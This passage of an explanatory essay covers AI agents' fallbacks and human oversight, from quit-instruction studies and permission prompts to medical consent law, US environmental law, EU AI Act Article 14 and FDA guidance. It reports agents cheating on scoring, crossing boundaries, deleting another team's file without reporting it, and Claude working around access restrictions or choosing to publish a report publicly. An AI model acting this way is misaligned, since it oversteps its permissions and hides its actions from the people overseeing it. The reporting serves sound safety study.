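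Arora and colleagues didn't test coding agents or long jobs, and they note that a suitable fallback can be hard to specify. In all three tests, the model also chose when to fall back, and a user could at most ask for more or less caution. The model's fallback isn't necessarily what the user would have done, so an agent's choice of fallback can need as much checking as its original proposal. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case in which Claude, the company's AI model, couldn't upload a report to an internal drive, and its fallback was to publish the report on a public website. An automatic check blocked this and prompted the user to decide what to do.

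### Telling an agent that it may quit

Developers can also encourage an agent to stop, without having to retrain it. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tested this with 12 language models on 144 simulated jobs, which involved things like bank accounts, health records and door locks. Each instruction left out something important. In one example, a user asks the agent to give Alice Smith delivery access, and the agent could let in the wrong person unless it asks for clarification.

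Another language model scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. These are the average changes compared with agents that had no instruction about quitting:

| Added instruction | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| You can quit at any time | +0.17 | −0.01 |
| You must quit if you can't rule out harm or need more information | +0.40 | −0.03 |

Telling agents when to quit helped much more than just permitting them to. Bonagiri and colleagues conclude that agents have a "compulsion to act". The models, all now old, also differed a lot. Under the stricter instruction, Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of the jobs, and its safety score rose from 1.0 to 2.2 with almost no loss of helpfulness. GPT-4o's helpfulness fell by about a quarter, and the smallest Llama model never quit. GPT-5, the safest model without any instruction, quit 12% of the jobs, and its safety score rose from 1.8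 to 2.1.

These results probably understate how much quitting would reduce helpfulness in ordinary use. Every job contained a trap, and most of the models scored only about 1 out of 3 for helpfulness even without quitting, so their scores had little room to fall. On routine jobs, an agent that quits whenever it can't rule out harm might get very little done.

In this study, quitting also ended the job at once. An agent working on the clinic's database could follow the instruction and still leave half the computers on the old column. A better instruction would tell the agent to return to a safe state, then stop and list what it has changed.

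### Breaking a rule instead of failing openly

Some agents neither do the job properly nor admit that they can't. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests run by an AI security company, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The rate is the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, cheating includes tampering with the scoring and crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected. These are some of the rates in early December 2026:

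| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide. Claude Opus 5.5 also has a rate of 4.1%, with a range from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order of models with similar rates is uncertain. But the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance. The rates don't measure how often agents failed openly, since an agent that honestly completed every task and one that honestly reported failure every time would both score zero.

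Faisal describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion. Not reporting it made the deletion worse, because people can't restore a file until they know it's gone.

Similar behaviour has occurred outside simulated tests. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four categories of actions, two of which consist of working around a restriction, either on access to data or on Claude's own web tool. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact. Still, Claude had a harmless fallback, which was to report that it couldn't get what it needed. Training that rewards only finished work gives an agent the same reason to bypass a restriction as to guess, though the behaviour may have other causes.

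### What people do with permission prompts

A developer can make an agent ask a person before acting instead of relying on its own judgement. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked by default before every command and file change. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this led to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

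Users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. In a more informative experiment with 1,053 paid testers, researchers replaced one prompt partway through each tester's coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers may have been less careful than usual because the code wasn't their own, or more careful because they knew someone was evaluating them.

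Anthropic's automatic check, called auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught six commands that the check missed, so using both would have stopped 89.6%. Anthropic sells this product, and the comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often the check would block safe ones.

Auto mode became the default for new sessions on several of Anthropic's plans in August 2026. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, and the agent can't make progress, the system goes back to asking the person. In the experiment, this fallback was much worse at catching dangerous commands. People might read a prompt more carefully after a series of blocks, but a developer would have to test that before calling the fallback safe.

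### What happens if the answer is no?

Claude Code's users reject 39% of the agent's whole plans but only 3% of its requests to take a single action. Users probably rejected many of those plans because they wanted something different, not because the plans were dangerous. A plan is also easy to turn down because the agent hasn't started yet and can revise it.

In the middle of a job, it is much less clear what "no" will do. The agent might abandon the job, try another route or leave the database half changed. Someone who doesn't know which may say yes just to avoid a mess. So a prompt should describe both outcomes:

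> The agent wants to delete the backup of the old dose column. If you say yes, you can't recover notes such as "with food". If you say no, the clinic keeps using the new column and the backup stays where it is. You can delete it later.

The agent shouldn't be the only source for the last line, since it might be wrong about what stopping would do. The developer could base that line on a restore procedure the clinic has already tried on a copy of the database.

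Anthropic's experiment didn't compare different wordings, so it doesn't show whether this would help. Researchers could repeat it and show half the testers what happens if they answer "no". They should also include safe commands, to check whether the extra line makes people refuse those more often too.

### Every step, or only the irreversible ones?

If people pay less attention with every prompt, an agent should save its prompts for the steps that matter. Take a job with 60 actions, of which three are irreversible and come at the end. Suppose that a prompt takes ten seconds to answer and that people catch dangerous commands at the rates in Anthropic's experiment:

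| | Ask before every action | Ask only before irreversible actions |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 60 | 3 |
| Time spent answering | 10 minutes | 30 seconds |
| Chance of catching a dangerous action at the end | about 5% | about 17% |

Asking less often is faster and more than triples the chance of catching the dangerous action. But a 17% chance is still poor, so cutting the number of prompts isn't enough by itself. The person could spend some of the saved time on the three remaining prompts, and an automatic check could also screen every action.

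The argument for asking at every step is that nobody has to know in advance which steps are irreversible. Whether a step is irreversible can depend on what the agent has already done, as the two deletions in the clinic's database show. A check therefore has to examine the current state as well as the command. Anthropic's check does this in at least one situation. Before a command that could discard unsaved programming work, it checks whether there is any.

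Some mistakes are also expensive even though people can undo them. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of AI agents misbehaving, which a language model sorted by severity:

| Harm | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| No real damage | 40.7% |
| Recoverable loss | 38.1% |
| Real cost to recover | 17.1% |
| Irreversible or critical | 3.4% |

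Nobody has verified these reports, and people probably post about some kinds of incident more than others. But five times as many reports fall into the "real cost to recover" category as into the worst category. If agents asked only before strictly irreversible steps, they wouldn't ask before many steps that are hard to undo. It is better for them to ask whenever undoing a step would be much harder than answering a prompt.

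Actions that affect other people often meet that test. An engineer quoted in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* uses auto mode for all his own coding, but reviews the agent's actions himself when the work affects other teams.

In the clinic, the agent could present the whole plan for approval, then make the backup and fill the new column without asking again. It should ask before switching the software, because after that a wrong number could reach a patient. Then it could delete the old column and wait a month before asking whether to delete the backup. By then the staff would know whether they miss the notes.

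## What do laws, professions and AI developers already require?

Developers mostly decide whether an agent keeps a clinic's backup or a screen shows the clinic's current dosing rule. By contrast, British doctors and US government agencies have long had to describe the alternatives to what they propose. The newer rules for AI focus more on a person's power to refuse or stop.

A rule can require that a fallback exists, that people can still use it, or that they see it. If a hospital keeps its old dosing protocol on file, the fallback exists. Staff can use it only if they still know how to apply it and the pharmacy still stocks the drug. Even then, they see the protocol's dose only if the screen shows it.

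### Telling patients about the alternatives

When British doctors recommend a treatment, they have to explain why and describe the reasonable alternatives, including taking no action. The General Medical Council also tells them not to pressure patients to accept, and to be aware of how their own preferences affect their language. If the decision has a time limit, the doctor should say so and explain what delay would mean. This guidance addresses slanted wording and a fallback that expires, two of the problems that a screen with two doses can have.

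Courts enforce a similar duty. In the UK Supreme Court case *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), a pregnant woman with diabetes had a 9–10% risk of shoulder dystocia, in which the baby's shoulders get stuck during birth. Her doctor mentioned neither this risk nor the alternative of a caesarean, and the baby was injured. The doctor's policy was not to mention the risk because most women who knew of it would ask for a caesarean, which she thought was usually not in their interest.

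The court decided that this choice belonged to the patient. A doctor must take reasonable care to make sure patients know the material risks of a recommended treatment and any reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to find it significant, or if the doctor should realise that this particular patient would.

According to the judgment, this test cannot be reduced to percentages. In the dosing clinic, success rates of "90 of 100" and "80 of 100" don't show what happens to the other patients. If the AI's dose causes a stroke when it fails, while the rule's dose leaves a headache untreated, many patients would choose the rule's dose despite its lower success rate.

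The judges also said that a doctor doesn't fulfil the duty by bombarding a patient with technical information or routinely demanding a signature. The same criticism applies to an AI agent that asks for approval 50 times in a session, because a user can have the chance to refuse each time without knowing what would happen if they did.

There are exceptions for emergencies, for patients who don't want to know, and for information that would seriously harm the patient's health. The judges answered the objection that consultations are too short for all this by saying that a legal duty makes even hurried doctors pause, and that respect for patients' dignity requires the discussion in any case. The dignity argument doesn't depend on patients making better decisions, so someone who accepts it could support showing people their fallback even if experiments found no improvement in results.

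### Who decides which alternatives are reasonable?

Eight years later, the same court had to decide who chooses the alternatives. In *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), a cardiologist hadn't discussed anti-inflammatory drugs with a man who had come to hospital with chest pains, because she didn't think they were appropriate for him. The court applied the "professional practice test". Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Deciding what alternative treatments are reasonable* explains that the test is whether a responsible body of medical opinion would accept what the doctor did.

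Doctors still can't mention only the option they prefer (Crown Office Chambers, *McCulloch*, 2023). Suppose a doctor considers three of five possible treatments reasonable, and a responsible body of colleagues supports that view. She has to tell the patient about all three, even if she would always recommend the same one, but she doesn't have to mention the other two.

This would be a sensible division of labour for AI advice too. Clinicians would decide which alternatives appear on the screen, and the person using it would choose among them. A supplier that left out the clinic's current rule because its own software ranked that rule lower would be making a decision that should belong to the clinicians.

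However, doctors owe these duties to their patients, and software suppliers don't owe them to doctors. A doctor who sees only the AI's recommended dose still has to describe the reasonable alternatives to the patient, even though the software doesn't list them.

The Montgomery case also contains some evidence that disclosure changes decisions. The doctor testified that diabetic women in general would request a caesarean if they knew of the risk, and the health board's expert said that warning women at risk would "make most women simply request caesarean section". These are two clinicians' opinions, not a count of what informed women chose. The trial judge found that Mrs Montgomery would have made the same choice if she had known of the risk, but the Supreme Court reversed that finding. Even if disclosure does change decisions, it may not improve them, and the doctor expected it to make them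 worse.

### The "no action" alternative

The US National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to publish a detailed statement before major actions that significantly affect the environment, such as building a motorway. The original Act called only for "alternatives to the proposed action", as a primer from the Federal Transit Administration shows. The White House's Council on Environmental Quality wrote the implementing rules that required agencies to include the alternative of no action.

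In 2023, Congress added the phrase "no action alternative" to the National Environmental Policy Act. The current text, published on GovInfo, requires agencies to consider "a reasonable range of alternatives" that are feasible and "meet the purpose and need of the proposal". For a no action alternative, they must also analyze any negative environmental impacts of not going ahead. The Council on Environmental Quality withdrew its rules in 2025, so the duty now rests on the Act and each agency's own procedures.

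Critics complain that agencies often write the no-action option in order to reject it. The agency that wants the project usually also describes what would happen without it, and the Act makes a one-sided description easy because it expressly requires agencies to describe the harms of not acting, but not the benefits. The Act's reference to purpose and need can also put the no-action option at a disadvantage. If an agency defines its purpose as building a four-lane road through a valley, leaving the valley alone fails by definition. If the purpose is to shorten journeys, the agency can at least compare journey times with and without the road.

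If an AI adviser's task is defined as "choose a new dose", keeping the old one doesn't count as an answer. A clinic should therefore define the task as treating the patient.

The Council on Environmental Quality stated the aim of its old rules: "it is not better documents but better decisions that count". But the Act only requires agencies to study certain things and leaves the choice to them, so an agency can fairly describe the option of taking no action and then build the road anyway. Whether the duty to describe that option changes decisions is also hard to measure. Counting how often agencies choose no action would miss projects that officials dropped or redesigned early because they expected the comparison to look bad. Researchers would need to compare similar projects with and without the duty.

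### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act gives people powers over an AI system but not information about their alternatives to it. Under Article 14, the supplier of a high-risk AI system must design it so that the people overseeing it can decide not to use it in a particular situation. According to the European Commission, they must also be able to "disregard, override or reverse" its output, or stop the system in a safe state. The supplier must also help them stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

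The article does not require that people be shown what will happen if they override the system. A dosing screen with a "reject" button, plus a training session on automation bias, could arguably comply without showing the current rule.

The power to reverse an output could have larger consequences for agents. Read strictly, it would oblige a developer to keep a way to undo an agent's actions, such as the backup of the clinic's notes, because nobody can reverse the deletion of the only copy. But suppliers have to provide these powers only "as appropriate and proportionate", so how long to keep a backup and who should pay for it are open to argument.

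The article also sets a default for software that identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features. The organisation using it can't act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, so if nobody responds, the default is to take no action. The two-person rule doesn't apply to police, migration, border or asylum uses where the law treats it as disproportionate, although a false match could be especially harmful there.

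None of this applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards that suppliers need were late:

| Type of high-risk system | Article 14 applies from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under EU safety law, such as many medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

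Systems already on the market by the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A private clinic that installs dosing software in early 2028 and keeps the same design might therefore never benefit from Article 14, although medical device laws would still apply.

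### Lists and single recommendations in US medical software

In the US, the number of options on the screen can affect whether a program counts as a medical device. A 2016 law exempts some software that advises health professionals. To qualify, it must meet four conditions:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as heart traces.
2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or clinical guidelines.
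3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The Food and Drug Administration's nonbinding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), sets out the conditions under which software isn't regulated as a medical device. Software that lists treatment options, even ranked ones, meets the third condition, but software that gives a "specific preventive, diagnostic, or treatment output or directive" doesn't. Suppliers can still sell software that gives such an output or directive, but they may first have to meet the requirements for medical devices.

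The FDA had already restricted specific recommendations in its 2022 guidance, to limit automation bias. The law firm Sidley (2022) objected that the Act contains no such restriction. Another firm, Frier Levitt, describes the criticism that the FDA was making developers add artificial choices where clinical guidelines pointed to a single best treatment.

The evidence for preferring lists is also weak. In Sivaraman's experiment, physicians given several options did no better than those given a single recommendation. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) points out that the FDA cites only one article, from 2004, to support its concern about automation bias.

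In January 2026, the FDA relaxed its enforcement of the rule without changing its reading of the law. If only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other conditions, the agency doesn't intend to enforce the requirements for medical devices. Software that gives a single recommendation still fails the third condition under the FDA's text, though Cooley describes it as escaping classification as a device. The FDA can therefore withdraw its leniency if it later decides that a product needs regulation, as DLA Piper (2026) explains.

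The guidance doesn't define "clinically appropriate", according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The FDA's examples suggest that it interprets the term generously. In one example, a program recommends a specific antibiotic. In another, a program assigns people with chronic back pain to a single course of care, such as conservative treatment or referral to a surgical specialist, although a doctor could reasonably consider both for some of these patients.

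The FDA is stricter when time is short. It would still oversee the same back-pain software if the software advised on injuries that might need immediate treatment. Faruq and Deoras (2026) explain in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a presentation for the agency, that automation bias increases in urgent situations because people have less time to consider other information. They also count it as automation bias when someone fails to act because the software didn't prompt them to. The clinicians who missed treatments after an AI deferred to them may have made this kind of error.

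Suppose the dosing clinic is in the US, its software meets the other three conditions, and both 6 mg and 5 mg are appropriate for a patient. A screen that shows only "6 mg" gives a single directive even though two doses are appropriate, so the new exception, read literally, doesn't cover it. A screen that lists both doses would meet the third condition. The guidance therefore gives the supplier a reason to show the fallback when it is a good option.

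But the supplier could also list 6, 6.5 and 7 mg, because the FDA asks for options and all of them can come from the AI. A doctor with this list would have more choices but still not see the current rule.

The FDA's advice on the fourth condition may be more useful to the doctor. The agency recommends describing the patients in the software's data, reporting any groups for whom its performance is untested or highly variable, and flagging missing information about the patient being treated. This could help a doctor recognise a patient unlike those in the data. But this information covers only the AI's record, so the doctor would still need to know that the current rule works for 80% of such patients.

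### What developers ask of their own systems

AI developers also write rules for what a model should do when it can't or shouldn't carry out a task. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave, treats refusal as always available. Under Microsoft's September 2026 draft code of conduct, models should fail a task rather than work around the rules. Both documents give the AI a fallback, which matters because some agents cheat when they can't finish a job properly.

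However, an AI's fallback may be of little use to the person. If an agent refuses to continue halfway through converting a clinic's database, it has followed the rule but left the staff with a half-converted system.

A design pattern from Microsoft is more specific about what should happen next. When an AI is too uncertain to act, the designer should have it fall back to an older technology, a simpler model or a person. The pattern also lists common mistakes:

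- The system falls back too late to prevent the problem.
- The person doesn't notice the signal to take over.
- The person doesn't know how to take over, or what to do afterwards.

These are all ways a fallback can exist but be unusable. If engineers at Cruise or Waymo had worked through the list, they would have found a question about timing, but none about what happens when hundreds of cars fall back at once.

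Microsoft doesn't always expect the user to know about the fallback. If an older technology gives nearly the same result as the AI, the switch to it may go unnoticed. If people would notice the switch, designers should consider telling them or letting them make it themselves, particularly when the stakes are high. Only a handover to a person always requires notice, early enough for that person to agree or react. In every case, the fallback starts after the AI has failed to reach a decision, so a bad proposal made with high confidence wouldn't trigger it.

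### Two proposals that go further

Under Forethought's draft instructions, an AI is an adviser, "not a decision-maker". It should point out overlooked alternatives more readily when the decision has large consequences or the user seems to be looking at it too narrowly, but hold back if the user would just find the suggestion frustrating. A suggested test is whether the user would thank the AI for raising the alternative, now or later.

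The draft doesn't specifically ask the AI to describe what happens if the user changes nothing. In one of its own examples, a product manager who wants to do something else asks for options. The model answer suggests starting a company, joining a startup, consulting, or moving into a related field such as investing. It leaves out staying in the current job, which is understandable because the user asked about leaving. But staying is the user's fallback, and it might look better if they could change teams or work fewer hours.

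The note is based on only a couple of days' work and describes its conclusions as very tentative. It reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, given the same scenarios, often went straight into a detailed analysis, even when they lacked the context to give a useful one. An adviser that doesn't know what a person is doing now can't describe their fallback, so it needs to ask first.

*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) examines what happens to the alternatives after someone takes the advice. One of its examples is a student who chooses computer science because AI seems to make the degree valuable, while AI is also changing the entry-level jobs the degree leads to. If the plan fails, the student can't simply return to the original choice, because places on other courses, savings and several years may be gone.

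Ji argues that institutions should "preserve and repair foreclosed alternatives". Institutions would keep lasting records of the assumptions and values behind an AI's recommendations, let people revisit decisions, and help them return to options they abandoned on earlier advice. Ji also argues that systems should keep alternatives visible until people commit irreversibly.

A record can't reopen a closed option by itself, but it can help the student argue for a second chance by showing that the advice depended on an assumption, such as that companies would keep hiring junior programmers. Ji's argument is philosophical and isn't based on an experiment. It also doesn't settle who should pay for second chances or how long an institution should keep them available. A university could hardly hold a place open for ten years, though it could for one.

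Ji also raises an objection to relying on visible options, which is that people can have plenty of them and still lack a real choice if an AI has already shaped what looks realistic or worth wanting. For someone choosing a career, even the description of staying where they are might come from the AI. The dosing clinic has an easier problem, because its current rule and the records of its results predate the software.

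### Existing, usable or shown

These rules and proposals cover different parts of keeping a fallback visible:

| Rule or proposal | Must a fallback exist? | Must people be able to use it? | Must they see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK consent rules for doctors | Yes, patients can refuse treatment | Yes, without pressure | Yes |
| US environmental law | Not beyond the option of not acting | No | Yes, in the published statement |
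| Article 14, from 2027–28 | Yes, people can override or stop the system | Yes, as appropriate | No |
| FDA guidance | No | No | It favours lists of options, which needn't include the fallback |
| Microsoft's design pattern | Yes | Yes | Always at a handover to a person, otherwise sometimes |
| Forethought's draft | No | No | It encourages alternatives in general |
| Ji's proposal | Yes | Yes, even after a plan fails | Yes, until an irreversible step |

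Only the first three rows describe law, and Article 14 isn't in force for high-risk systems yet. Anthropic's constitution and Microsoft's draft code are among the rules that ensure a fallback exists, but the fallback they guarantee is the AI's refusal or failure.

The law requires doctors and government agencies to show alternatives, but not the suppliers of the software that advises them. A supplier could therefore satisfy Article 14 of the EU AI Act with a screen that shows the clinic only "6 mg" and a button to reject it. A doctor using that screen in Britain would still have to tell the patient about the 5 mg dose if it was a reasonable alternative, and would have to look it up elsewhere.
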